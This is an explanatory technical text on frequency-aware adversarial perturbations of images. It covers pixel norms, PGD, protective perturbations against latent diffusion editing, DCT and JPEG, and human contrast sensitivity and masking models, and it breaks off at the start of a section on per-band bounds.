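# Frequency-aware adversarial perturbations of images: human sensitivity to spatial frequency and colour, and attacks on image generators

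## Adversarial perturbations of images and how their size is limited

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes a machine-learning model fail while people notice little or nothing. It is usually written δ, so an original image x becomes x + δ. Most methods keep δ small with a uniform-norm budget, which limits the change in every pixel value to the same number ε (often 8/255 or 16/255 of the full range), whatever the picture shows. People miss some very fine patterns and many colour changes that an image file records in full, but immediately see other changes of the same numerical size. Frequency-aware methods try to exploit this by making the limit on δ depend on spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern repeats per unit of distance.

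The case for them is an argument with three premises:

1. The eye is insensitive in certain bands of spatial frequency and colour.
2. The model responds to changes in those bands.
3. The change is still there when the model reads the image.

If all three premises hold, a perturbation that puts its energy in those bands should do more damage for the same visibility, or the same damage while being less visible. The rest of the text tests this argument, mainly on image generators. Any one premise can be false even if the other two are true, and the premises may also conflict. JPEG compression, for instance, saves space by discarding detail that people hardly see, so their insensitivity to that detail can support premise 1 but count against premise 3.

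### Norms and projected gradient descent

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out adversarial examples, as such altered images are known, in image classification. To say how small a change is, one treats the image as a list of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The two measures that matter here are

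‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

The L2 norm adds up the squared changes over the whole image. The L∞ norm measures only the largest single change. Carlini and Wagner describe a limit on it as allowing each pixel to change by up to a fixed maximum, with no limit on how many pixels change.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies this norm by the precision of image files. A file with 8 bits per value discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation whose every element is smaller than that. The argument is sound, but it only covers budgets of about one step (1/255). Attacks on generators commonly use budgets of eight or sixteen steps, and the claim that nobody sees changes of that size is an empirical one.

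"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to show why tiny changes can add up. If the model computes a weighted sum w·x, a perturbation δ shifts the sum by w·δ. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the largest shift comes from setting δ = ε·sign(w), which moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the sum. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ norm of δ stays at ε. A 512×512 colour image has n = 786,432. If the signs of δ were random and the weights all had the same magnitude, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be only εm√n, about 890 times smaller for an image of this size. This is why adversarial perturbations have a much larger effect than random noise of the same amplitude.

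Deep networks are not linear, but over a short distance their loss L (the quantity that measures how badly the model does) behaves roughly as if they were. One can therefore put the gradient of L in place of w and take one step, δ = ε·sign(∇L), which is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

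xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

where α is the step size and Π returns the result to the allowed set, meaning the nearest image that respects the limit on δ. For an L∞ limit the projection is trivial: clip each value to within ε of the original. For an L2 limit one shrinks δ until its norm fits. An attack that wants to lower a loss, such as the distance to some target, steps with a minus sign.

Mądry and colleagues tested small digit and object classifiers by restarting PGD from up to 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as a sign that an attacker with access to gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. The procedure does not depend on the L∞ norm, so a frequency-aware attack can keep the gradient step and replace the set of allowed perturbations, or add a penalty on δ to the loss. The people who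 made L∞ standard did not claim that it models vision. Mądry and colleagues called more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity to a human.

### Latent diffusion models and two ways to disrupt them

Most of this work targets image generators called latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, and Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, follows it. Such a model has two parts, which its developers train one after the other.

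The first part is an autoencoder. Its encoder E turns an image x into a smaller array z = E(x), called the latent, and its decoder turns latents back into images. The encoder shrinks each side of the image by a fixed factor, which is 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A 512×512 image, which has 786,432 values, becomes a 64×64 latent with four channels, which has 16,384.

The second part is a denoising network that works only on latents. In training, one takes the latent of a real image, mixes in random noise η to a degree that depends on a step number t, and has the network predict the noise from the mixture zₜ and a text prompt c. If η̂ is the prediction, training lowers the average of

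‖η − η̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

over images, steps and noise samples. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of it at each step under the guidance of the prompt, and decodes the result. To edit an existing picture, it starts from that picture's latent instead.

People want to block this last ability. In image classification, an attack usually serves someone who wants the model to fail against its owner's interests. Most published attacks on generators serve the owner of an image, who adds a protective perturbation to a photograph or painting before posting it so that a generator cannot edit it well or learn to imitate its style. As a result, papers use "attacker" and "defender" in opposite ways. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023), the adversary is the person who edits the picture, although the paper also calls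 its own methods attacks. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) notes this reversal and uses the terms "protector" and "unauthorized editor". Here, the protector is whoever adds δ, and the editor is whoever runs a generator on the altered image or fine-tunes one on it. The order of moves also matters, because the protector publishes once and cannot respond to whatever processing the editor tries afterwards.

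The encoder attack goes for the latent. Salman and colleagues choose a target latent z′, for example that of a plain grey image, and use PGD to find the δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − z′‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The denoising network then receives an encoding that resembles the grey image's, so the edit starts from that instead of from the content of the protected photograph. The protector needs access to the encoder, but not to the denoising network or the prompt that the editor will type.

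The diffusion attack targets the denoising step. In *Adversarial Example Does Good*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) alter an image to increase the training loss described above. Each iteration of their method, AdvDM, draws a fresh noise sample, computes the gradient of the denoising error with respect to the pixels, and takes a signed step that increases the error. Their experiments used 40 steps of 1/255 each. The model cannot denoise the altered image well, and a style or subject that an editor tries to extract from it comes out distorted. Salman and colleagues use "diffusion attack" for a different method, which pushes the final output of the whole generator towards a target image and does not raise the denoising error as such. Here, "diffusion attack" means an attack that raises the training loss, as AdvDM does, and the method of Salman and colleagues is called an end-to-end attack.

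Salman and colleagues compared their two attacks on 60 edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used the similarity index SSIM, on which 1 means identical, to measure how closely an edit of the protected image resembled the same edit of the unprotected one. Random noise of equal amplitude, which they regard as harmless, lowered the score to 0.75, and this is the baseline for the encoder attack's 0.58 and the end-to-end attack's 0.50. Under the encoder attack, the model still followed the prompt. When asked for two men at a wedding, it dressed them in wedding suits, though with artefacts. The end-to-end attack removed the suits, but computing the gradient through all the denoising steps required more than the 40 GB of memory on their largest graphics processor, so they used only a few steps.

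*MIRAGE* (2026) attributes later work's focus on encoders to this drawback. A better reason may be the finding, reported in the survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), that the encoder is the weak point and that denoising networks withstand direct attacks on the latent even at larger perturbation budgets. Both the diffusion attack and the end-to-end attack send gradients back through the encoder to reach the pixels, so some of their effect probably also comes from a corrupted latent. Many protection methods combine the losses. In *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023), the combined loss transferred better from one method of imitating paintings to another.

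The encoder also gives the strongest initial reason to doubt premise 2. Rombach and colleagues wanted a latent space without the high-frequency detail that people do not perceive, so that the denoising network would not spend computation on it. If their encoder removed all such detail, a change confined to it would not affect the latent, and the argument for frequency-aware perturbations would fail for this family of models. Small perturbations do change the latent, so the encoder keeps some of what people overlook, but this does not show which frequencies it keeps. A changed latent also does not guarantee a spoiled edit. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that in most scenarios the edits of protected images still came out well and matched the prompt.

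### Splitting an image by frequency and colour

To limit δ by frequency one first has to take it apart, and the literature uses three transforms for this.

The discrete Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of sinusoidal waves, each with a frequency, a direction, an amplitude and a phase. Frequency in an image file is measured in cycles per pixel, and along a row or column it runs from 0, a constant value, to 0.5, where neighbouring pixels alternate. The squared amplitudes form the power spectrum. Researchers often average it over rings of equal frequency, as Kim and colleagues do, to get a single curve of power from coarse to fine detail.

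The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does much the same with cosines only, and image compression applies it to small blocks. For an 8×8 block with pixel values p(x, y) the coefficients are

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ p(x, y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

In the sum, x, y, u and v each run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 at index 0 and 1 elsewhere. F(0, 0) is proportional to the mean of the block. Index u corresponds to a frequency of u/16 cycles per pixel, so the block resolves frequencies from 1/16 to 7/16. Much lower frequencies appear only as differences between the means of neighbouring blocks.

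A one-level discrete wavelet transform (DWT) splits an image once into coarse and fine content and keeps track of position. The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes each 2×2 block with top row a, b and bottom row c, d and computes four numbers: (a+b+c+d)/2 for the coarse content, (a−b+c−d)/2 for change from left to right, (a+b−c−d)/2 for change from top to bottom, and (a−b−c+d)/2 for diagonal detail. These numbers form four arrays, each half the width and height of the image, and the last three contain the fine detail.

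Colour needs a transform of its own. Files and screens use red, green and blue (RGB), but each of the three mixes brightness with colour. The YCbCr system separates them. For values from 0 to 255, as in JPEG,

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Cb = 128 + 0.564(B − Y)

Cr = 128 + 0.713(R − Y)

Y is luma, the brightness channel. Cb and Cr, the chroma channels, record how far the blue and red values depart from it.

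JPEG combines these pieces, and its steps come up often below. Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), whose *DCT-Shield* places a protective perturbation inside the JPEG pipeline, describe the steps in order as follows.

1. The encoder converts RGB to YCbCr.
2. It reduces the resolution of the two chroma channels. Halving their width and height leaves 1.5 values per pixel in place of 3.
3. It cuts each channel into 8×8 blocks and applies the DCT.
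4. It divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantization table, scaled according to the quality setting, and rounds to a whole number. The entries are generally larger for high frequencies, which therefore lose the most precision.
5. It packs the whole numbers with a lossless code.

Decoding reverses these steps, but it cannot recover the detail in the picture or in δ lost to averaging in step 2 and rounding in step 4. If δ does not change a coefficient enough to make it round to a different whole number, the saved file contains no trace of δ in that coefficient.

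### Measures of image difference

Norms describe δ by itself. Papers usually add measures that compare two images, or two sets of images:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE) in decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values on the 0–255 scale. Higher means closer. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolkit for testing robustness, divides the values by their allowed range before it computes the MSE, which leaves the PSNR unchanged if the peak becomes 1.
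- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares means, variances and covariances in small windows; identical images score 1.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a distance between the internal activations of a trained network for the two images, with weights that its developers fitted to human judgements. Lower means closer.
- DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses network activations, but scores structure and texture separately, so that one patch of grass can replace another at little cost. Lower means closer.
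- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images through the mean and covariance of their network features. Lower means closer.

A protector wants these scores to show a small difference between the original and the protected image, which means the perturbation is hard to see, but a large difference between an edit of the original and an edit of the protected image. Bala and colleagues use FID for both comparisons. Some protectors also use such a score to limit the perturbation. According to Peng and colleagues, Glaze, a tool against the imitation of artists' styles, constrains its perturbation with LPIPS instead of a norm. It is still unclear how well any of these scores agrees with human viewers, and this directly affects comparisons between attacks.

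### Three patterns with equal norms

Suppose every value in a flat grey 512×512-pixel image is 128, and each value is changed by exactly 8 levels, with the same change in red, green and blue at each pixel. The result could be a checkerboard of single pixels, alternately lighter and darker. It could also be a pattern of vertical stripes, each 32 pixels wide, or a flat image 8 levels lighter than the original.

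All three perturbations have an L∞ norm of 8/255, an L2 norm of (8/255)·√786,432 ≈ 27.8, and a mean squared error of 64, which gives a PSNR of 10·log₁₀(255²/64) ≈ 30.1 dB. But they look very different. The stripes are easy to see. The checkerboard merges into near-uniform grey once the pixels are small enough or the viewer is far enough away, because sensitivity to contrast depends on spatial frequency. The lighter image has no pattern, and a viewer would probably need to compare it with the original to notice the change.

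The transforms separate what the norms do not:

| Change of 8 levels | Main frequency, cycles per pixel | Largest 8×8 DCT coefficient | One-level Haar DWT | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel checkerboard | 0.5 in both directions | 52.5 in size at (7, 7), about two thirds of the energy | diagonal detail only | about 0.48 |
| Stripes 32 pixels wide | 1/64 across, 0 down | 64 in size at (0, 0), with alternating sign | coarse content only | about 0.93 |
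| Constant shift | 0 | 64 at (0, 0) | coarse content only | about 0.998 |

Here the stripes line up with the block edges, and SSIM uses its usual constants and window. SSIM distinguishes the three patterns, but it gives by far the worst score to the checkerboard, the pattern that disappears as the viewer steps back. A flat image is an extreme case for SSIM, so this result may not hold for other images, but it shows that a measure can be sensitive to frequency in a different way from people.

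The L2 norm treats the three alike because it has the same value whether it is computed from the pixels or from the frequency coefficients. This holds for the Fourier, cosine and wavelet transforms, which all preserve the sum of squares when suitably scaled. An L2 limit therefore weights energy equally at every frequency, as does PSNR, which depends only on the L2 norm and the size of the image. The L∞ norm of a pattern depends on its highest peak, however close together the peaks lie.

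These norms also don't distinguish changes in colour from changes in brightness. The uniform lightening above changed only luma. Raising red and blue by 8 levels across the grey image and lowering green by 8 gives the same L∞ norm, L2 norm and PSNR, but the change is almost entirely in colour: luma falls by only 1.4 levels, while Cb rises by 5.3 and Cr by 6.7.

Real attacks come close to this situation. The fast gradient sign method changes every value by exactly ε wherever the gradient is not zero. Apart from clipping at black and white, its PSNR therefore depends only on ε, and is 30.1 dB at 8/255 and 24.0 dB at 16/255 for any image and any model. PGD can change values by less than ε, but it also tends to leave many of them at the limit. Two perturbations with the same ε can therefore score the same on every norm-based measure in a paper and still differ greatly in how visible they are.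 Bala and colleagues run competing methods at 16/255 but set no pixel budget for their own, arguing that norms in RGB space do not reliably reflect what people see.

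## How visible a pattern is at each spatial frequency

Whether people notice a change in brightness depends on how large it is relative to the surrounding light and on how finely it repeats at the eye. Vision researchers measure this with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bars. In the simplest grating, luminance (the intensity of the light, in candelas per square metre, cd/m²) varies as a sine wave around a fixed mean. Its contrast is

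C = (Lmax − Lmin) / (2·Lmean)

A uniform field has a contrast of 0, and a grating whose dark bars reach full black has a contrast of 1. The threshold is the lowest contrast a person can detect. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5% means a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) gives sensitivity at each spatial frequency. Frequency is measured in cycles per degree of visual angle because visibility depends on the size of the pattern on the retina.

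### The sensitivity curve for brightness

In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) displayed gratings on a cathode-ray tube with a mean luminance of 500 cd/m². The pattern came and went every two seconds while the mean luminance stayed constant. The two researchers were the only observers, and they adjusted the contrast until the bars were barely detectable. With a screen window 2 degrees wide, their sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell for finer and coarser gratings.

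The shape of the sensitivity curve at low spatial frequencies depends on how many bars fit into view. Campbell and Robson found that a window 10 degrees wide substantially raised sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree, and that the gain disappeared when they narrowed the window to 2 degrees at the same distance. When the luminance was reduced 10,000-fold, from 500 to 0.05 cd/m², the curve moved to lower sensitivities and lower frequencies.

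A more recent model, *castleCSF*, has the same general shape. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted one set of equations to measurements from 18 studies. For static brightness patterns, their CSF is band-pass, meaning that it peaks at intermediate frequencies. They attribute the fall at high frequencies mainly to the eye's optics, which blur fine detail, and the fall at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells in the visual system suppress each other's responses. Sensitivity also drops away from the centre of gaze, usually faster for fine patterns than for coarse ones, but this does little to hide a perturbation because a viewer can look straight at any part of a picture.

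People's sensitivity to brightness patterns falls on both sides of the peak, so the common claim that they are more sensitive to lower frequencies is true only above it. *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions* points out that smooth gradients lie below the peak. A gradual change in brightness across a sky can be harder to see than the weave of a shirt at arm's length, even though its frequency is lower. Premise 1 is therefore true of brightness at both very high and very low frequencies.

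When a pattern flickers, lateral inhibition weakens and sensitivity stays high at low spatial frequencies. Flipping back and forth between an original and an altered image produces this flicker, so it probably reveals coarse changes that would go unnoticed in a single still image.

Many textbooks illustrate the CSF with the Campbell-Robson chart, a grating that becomes finer from left to right and changes in contrast from bottom to top. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function*, tested 170 people and found that the border of the chart's visible part does not trace the viewer's own CSF, although it seems to. The chart therefore cannot replace measuring a viewer's thresholds.

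Campbell and Robson also found evidence that the visual system handles different frequencies separately. A square-wave grating, which has sharp edges, is the sum of a sine wave at its own frequency and weaker ones at three times that frequency (the third harmonic), five times, seven times and so on. The first component has 4/π ≈ 1.27 times the contrast of the grating. If only that component mattered at threshold, sensitivity to the square wave should be 1.27 times as high as to a sine wave of the same frequency. For one observer the measured ratio was 1.28. Both observers could tell the two kinds of grating apart only once the third harmonic reached its own threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, this took about 40 times the contrast needed for detection. These results support frequency-aware limits, which give each band a separate perturbation budget, because they suggest that each band has its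 own threshold.

### From pixels to degrees

To convert a file's cycles per pixel into cycles per degree, one needs R, the number of image pixels per degree at the viewer's eye:

R = (pixels per centimetre) / arctan(1/D)

D is the viewing distance in centimetres, and the arctangent is in degrees. *DCT Basis Function Visibility* (Watson, Solomon and colleagues, 1994) gives an equivalent formula. A monitor with 96 pixels per inch has 37.8 pixels per centimetre. At 60 cm, one centimetre covers 0.955 degrees, so R is 39.6 pixels per degree. A phone with 460 pixels per inch has 181 pixels per centimetre. At 30 cm, one centimetre covers 1.91 degrees, so R is about 95.

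The frequency at the eye is R times the frequency in the file. For the horizontal patterns of an 8×8 DCT block, that is R·u/16:

| Viewing condition | Image pixels per degree | u = 1 | u = 4 | u = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96-ppi monitor at 60 cm | 39.6 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 17.3 |
| 460-ppi phone at 30 cm | 94.9 | 5.9 | 23.7 | 41.5 |
| Same monitor, fourfold zoom | 9.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The last three columns are in cycles per degree. On the phone, the finest pattern in the block is far out on the steep, high-frequency side of the sensitivity curve. After a fourfold zoom on the monitor, it is almost exactly at the peak, while u = 1 is on the coarse side, where sensitivity is lower. Zooming can therefore reverse which coefficients are easiest to see. How visible a "high frequency" pattern in a file is depends on the size at which the file is displayed and the viewing distance.

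The phone's figures also assume that one image pixel occupies one screen pixel, but apps often stretch a picture to the width of the screen. If a 512-pixel image fills a phone screen 1,200 pixels wide, R drops from 95 to about 40, and the phone loses its advantage over the monitor.

Watson and colleagues put the limit of human resolution at about 60 cycles per degree. The single-pixel checkerboard from the earlier example alternates in both directions, so its combined frequency is about 0.71 cycles per pixel. People can still see it on the monitor, at 28 cycles per degree, if the contrast is high enough, but not on the phone, where it reaches 67. The 32-pixel stripes are at only 0.6 cycles per degree on the monitor, but their sharp edges add components at 1.9, 3.1 and 4.3, close to the peak of human sensitivity. Campbell and Robson found that square waves below about 0.8 cycles per degree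 were easier to see than their first component alone would predict. A coarse perturbation therefore also has to be smooth to benefit from the eye's lower sensitivity at low frequencies.

### Thresholds for DCT coefficients

Engineers needed visibility thresholds to decide how coarsely JPEG may round each DCT coefficient. In a model from 1993, Ahumada, Watson and Peterson give the threshold T, the smallest visible amplitude in cd/m², as

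log T = log b, if f ≤ f₀

log T = log b + k·(log f − log f₀)², if f > f₀

The logarithms are base 10. For square pixels, the frequency of coefficient (u, v) is f = (R/16)·√(u² + v²). The constant b sets the lowest threshold, f₀ is the frequency at which thresholds start to rise, and k controls how fast they rise. All three depend on the screen's mean luminance. At 40 cd/m² the suggested parameters give f₀ ≈ 4.7 cycles per degree and k ≈ 1.73. For a horizontal or vertical pattern that covers 16×16 blocks, b is 0.25 cd/m², a contrast of about 0.6%.

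Under these settings, the threshold contrast for u = 7 is 2.2% on the monitor, 22% on the phone and 0.6% on the zoomed monitor. A screen's luminance grows roughly as a power of the pixel value, and *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images* (Watson, 1993) gives a typical exponent of about 2.3. If a perturbation on a mid-grey image consists of this one cosine pattern with an amplitude of 8 levels out of 255, its contrast is therefore about 14%. That is more than six times the threshold on the monitor, about two thirds of the threshold on the phone, and 23 times the threshold after zooming. The same δ, with the same norm, can thus be invisible or obvious depending on how people view it. With an amplitude of 16 levels, the pattern would be slightly above threshold even on the phone.

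These figures are only estimates, and the one for the phone is the least certain. Watson and colleagues measured thresholds for DCT patterns at 16, 32 and 64 pixels per degree, so 95 is outside the range they tested. In each trial, an observer saw two intervals in succession and had to pick the one containing a faint pattern on uniform grey. The threshold was the contrast that gave 82% correct answers, where guessing gives 50%. A just-noticeable difference (JND) is a threshold of this kind, defined for a particular detection rate and set of viewing conditions, and people still detect patterns below it some of the time. The fitted model had a root-mean-square error of 2.9 decibels, a factor of 1.4. It also needed a separate peak sensitivity for each resolution, and the angular size of the blocks only partly explained the differences.

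Diagonal patterns are harder to see than horizontal or vertical ones of the same frequency. The model raises their thresholds by up to a factor of 1.7, and the diagonal index (7, 7) also has a higher frequency than (7, 0). Together these effects give (7, 7) a threshold of about 8% on the monitor. Brightness changes at this index are the least visible in an 8×8 block at normal size.

Ahumada and colleagues deliberately keep the threshold flat below f₀ in their formula, although the true curve is band-pass. When a viewer steps back, every pattern moves to a higher frequency at the eye, so a coarse pattern that was hard to see up close can reach peak sensitivity. If a designer assumes peak sensitivity for all coarse patterns, no new artefact appears as the distance grows.

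But this choice doesn't help when a viewer moves closer or zooms in, which shifts fine patterns down towards the frequency where sensitivity peaks. Someone who wants a perturbation to stay invisible at every zoom level would have to assume peak sensitivity for fine patterns too. That would make the frequency-dependent limit flat and remove the case for putting brightness changes at high frequencies. For fine brightness patterns, Premise 1 therefore holds only if the viewer looks at the picture at roughly its normal size. This may be a reasonable assumption for people scrolling past a photograph, but less so for an artist inspecting a protected painting before posting it.

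### Luminance adaptation and contrast masking

The thresholds above are for patterns on a uniform background of average brightness. In a photograph, they vary from place to place. One reason is luminance adaptation, which means that a change must add more light to be visible in brighter surroundings. The smallest visible increment grows roughly with the square root of the background luminance in dim light, and in proportion to it in brighter light. In the proportional range, the threshold contrast stays constant, which is called Weber's law. Ashraf and colleagues found that Weber's law stops holding for static brightness patterns above roughly 1,000 to 2,000 cd/m², where sensitivity starts to decline.

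Watson approximates the effect for each 8×8 block k with

tₖ = t · (c₀₀ₖ / c̄₀₀)^0.649

where t is a coefficient's threshold at the mean luminance of the screen, c₀₀ₖ is the block's own (0, 0) coefficient, which is proportional to its mean, and c̄₀₀ is the value of that coefficient for a block of average luminance. If a block emits twice as much light, its thresholds are about 1.6 times as high.

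Bright areas can hide only slightly larger changes in pixel values than mid-tones, because the nonlinearity of displays cancels most of the rise in threshold with luminance. If luminance grows as g^2.3 with pixel value g, the light added by one extra level grows as g^1.3. The threshold in units of light grows as g^(2.3 × 0.649), or about g^1.49. Divided by the size of one step, the threshold in levels grows only as g^0.19, which is 14% for a doubling of g. In mid-tones and bright areas, a uniform limit in pixel values therefore already accounts for most of luminance adaptation.

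Dark areas are different. There the power law exaggerates how far thresholds fall, and one level adds very little light, so larger numerical changes can go unnoticed. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, who limit attacks on image classifiers by JNDs, use a curve with this property. For a local mean x on the 0–255 scale, the allowance A in levels is

A = 17·(1 − √(x/127)) + 3, if x ≤ 127

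A = 3·(x − 127)/128 + 3, if x > 127

The first line includes a constant of 3 that their printed formula omits, probably by mistake, because the two branches do not meet without it. The allowance is 20 levels at black, 3 at mid-grey and 6 at white. A uniform budget of 8/255, or 8 levels, is well over the limit in a flat grey area and stricter than necessary in a deep shadow.

Masking usually matters more for detailed pictures. Strong detail makes a similar pattern at the same place harder to see, and the effect is greatest when both have the same frequency and orientation. Watson's rule for the masked threshold m of a coefficient is

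m = max( t, |c|^w · t^(1−w) )

where t is now the threshold after luminance adaptation, c is the coefficient of the original image, and w lies between 0 and 1. If w is 0, masking has no effect. If w is 1, the threshold is proportional to the image's own coefficient once that coefficient exceeds t. Watson uses 0.7. With t = 2 and c = 20, the threshold rises from 2 to about 10.

The exponent of 0.7 may be too high. Watson and colleagues later tested DCT patterns on top of one another, and their fits gave exponents of only 0.32 to 0.40. For a coefficient ten times its threshold, these exponents raise the threshold by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, compared with 5 for an exponent of 0.7. For a coefficient a hundred times its threshold, the factors are 4.4 to 6.2, compared with 25. All these masking data came from one observer, who was also one of the researchers, so the smaller exponents are not definitive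 either. But a perturbation built on 0.7 could be several times more visible in textured areas than its designer expects.

The same experiment found substantial masking between neighbouring frequencies, which Watson's rule leaves out. Adding this masking to the model roughly halved the unexplained variance, from 16.5 to 8.95 squared decibels. So a change to a coefficient that is zero in the original image may still be partly masked if the coefficients at neighbouring frequencies are large.

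Zooming in also weakens masking less than it weakens the concealment predicted by the CSF alone, because δ and the detail that hides it move to lower frequencies together. The fourfold zoom on the monitor lowers the unmasked threshold for u = 7 by a factor of 3.6. Under Watson's rule, the masked threshold falls by a factor of only 1.5 if w is 0.7, or 2.2 if w is 0.4, as long as the original coefficient is well above threshold. This favours frequency-adaptive limits, which depend on the content of the image, over limits that depend on frequency alone. Masking doesn't help in skies, skin and other smooth areas, which have little detail to hide δ.

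Pixel-based JND models treat masking more crudely. The one that Wang and colleagues use estimates a texture allowance M from filters that respond to local detail in four directions, and combines it with the luminance allowance as

JND = M + A − 0.3·min(M, A)

The last term corrects for overlap between the two effects. With M = 10 and A = 3, a pixel may change by up to 12.1 levels. This formula gives every pixel its own limit but does not distinguish fine changes from coarse ones, so Wang and colleagues use a second model that works on frequency coefficients.

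### From single thresholds to whole pictures

Keeping every coefficient below its threshold does not make the whole perturbation invisible, because small errors add up across a picture. In Watson's model, an error e in one coefficient of one block counts as d = e/m JNDs. The pooled error for one DCT frequency over all blocks is

p = ( Σ |dₖ|^β )^(1/β)

with β = 4, a value that agrees with experiments on how people combine several faint patterns. A 512×512 image has 4,096 blocks. If each has an error of half a JND at the same frequency, the total is 0.5 × 4,096^(1/4) = 4 JNDs, although no single error is visible. This sum probably overstates pooling over a large picture, since nobody takes in all of it at once. Pooling over 16×16 blocks, the area that Ahumada and colleagues suggest, still gives 2 JNDs.

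For Lena, a standard test photograph, Watson found that keeping the pooled error to 1 JND per frequency required JPEG rounding steps between about one seventh and one third of those the single-coefficient thresholds would allow. He calls this level of error essentially lossless to the eye at 32 pixels per degree. The calculation already included luminance adaptation and masking, so pooling reduced the allowable error in that photograph more than the image's own detail increased it.

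Even so, under a fourth-power rule, doubling the number of equal errors raises the pooled visibility by only 19%. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, doubling the number of equally weighted changes doubles their effect on the output. A protector therefore gains more by changing many coefficients slightly than by changing a few heavily, if the model responds to all of them.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to adversarial perturbations. Ashraf and colleagues say contrast sensitivity explains vision only for a limited class of artificial stimuli, and treat it as a building block for models of complex images. A perturbation contains many frequencies and lies on top of faces, edges and text. Watson and colleagues observed that a faint grating can make a second one easier to detect if both have the same frequency and phase, which vision researchers call the dipper effect.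 They left those measurements out of their fits because rounding errors in natural images resemble noise, so they expected no such effect. An optimised δ is not random and may line up with structures in the picture, so in some places it could be visible even below the measured thresholds.

Sensitivity also varies with the viewer and the screen. Ashraf and colleagues put the expected variation between observers at 3.0 to 3.9 decibels, a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.6, and their model's error of 3.59 decibels is within that range. A change set exactly at the average threshold will be visible to many people with above-average sensitivity. A brighter screen also raises sensitivity over most of the ordinary range, especially to fine patterns. The protector doesn't know the viewer or the screen in advance, and leaving a margin for all of them means giving up some of the perturbation strength that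 the frequency-dependent thresholds would allow.

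## Ways to limit a perturbation by frequency

To use visibility thresholds in an attack, one has to turn them into a rule about δ. The discrete cosine transform makes this simple because it is linear, a property that *Feature Distillation* (2018), a proposal for defending classifiers with JPEG-style rounding, also relies on:

DCT(x + δ) = DCT(x) + DCT(δ)

The perturbation therefore has coefficients of its own, written Δ(u, v) below, and an attack can limit them separately from those of the image. Published attacks use four kinds of constraint:

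- A fixed band mask sets chosen coefficients of δ to zero.
- Per-band bounds give each frequency its own maximum, taken from visibility thresholds.
- A low-frequency penalty makes changes to the coarse content of the picture costly.
- Image-dependent limits allow more change where the picture has more detail to hide it.

Researchers developed all four methods on image classifiers. The results from before 2025 mostly come from older convolutional networks such as VGG, Inception and ResNet, so they still show what each constraint does to δ, but not how easily one could fool a current model.

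### Fixed band masks

A mask M is an array of ones and zeros, one for each frequency. The attack applies it with

δ ← IDCT(M ∘ DCT(δ))

where ∘ multiplies element by element and IDCT is the inverse transform. The result is the closest perturbation to δ that uses only the permitted frequencies, so PGD can use this step as a projection. The mask doesn't limit how strong those frequencies may be, and an attack still needs a norm budget alongside it.

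Early masks kept the low frequencies. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack by Chuan Guo and colleagues that searched at random among low DCT frequencies. They also describe work by Yash Sharma and colleagues showing that low-frequency perturbations fool both defended and undefended classifiers. Both groups limited the norm of δ in pixel space, but according to Deng and Karam, people easily see the resulting patterns even when the norm is small. These attacks used frequency to fool the model more efficiently, not to hide the change.

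Hiding δ normally calls for the opposite, a mask that keeps only the high spatial frequencies. This is justified if people cannot see anything the mask lets through at the amplitude the norm bound allows. But human sensitivity to frequency has no sharp cutoff, and a mask defined in cycles per pixel does not account for the screen or the viewing distance.

Deng and Karam tested masks combined with per-band bounds. They sorted the 64 coefficients of an 8×8 block by u + v into 10 low, 44 middle and 10 high frequencies, and measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. Against ResNet-50, perturbing the middle group alone gave a rate of 84.9%, the middle and high groups together 91.7%, and all frequencies 93.6%. The middle group did much better than the low or high group alone, but it has more than four times as many coefficients as either, so the comparison doesn't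 show which individual frequencies matter most.

### A separate bound for each band

Instead of switching bands on or off, Deng and Karam give each coefficient its own maximum:

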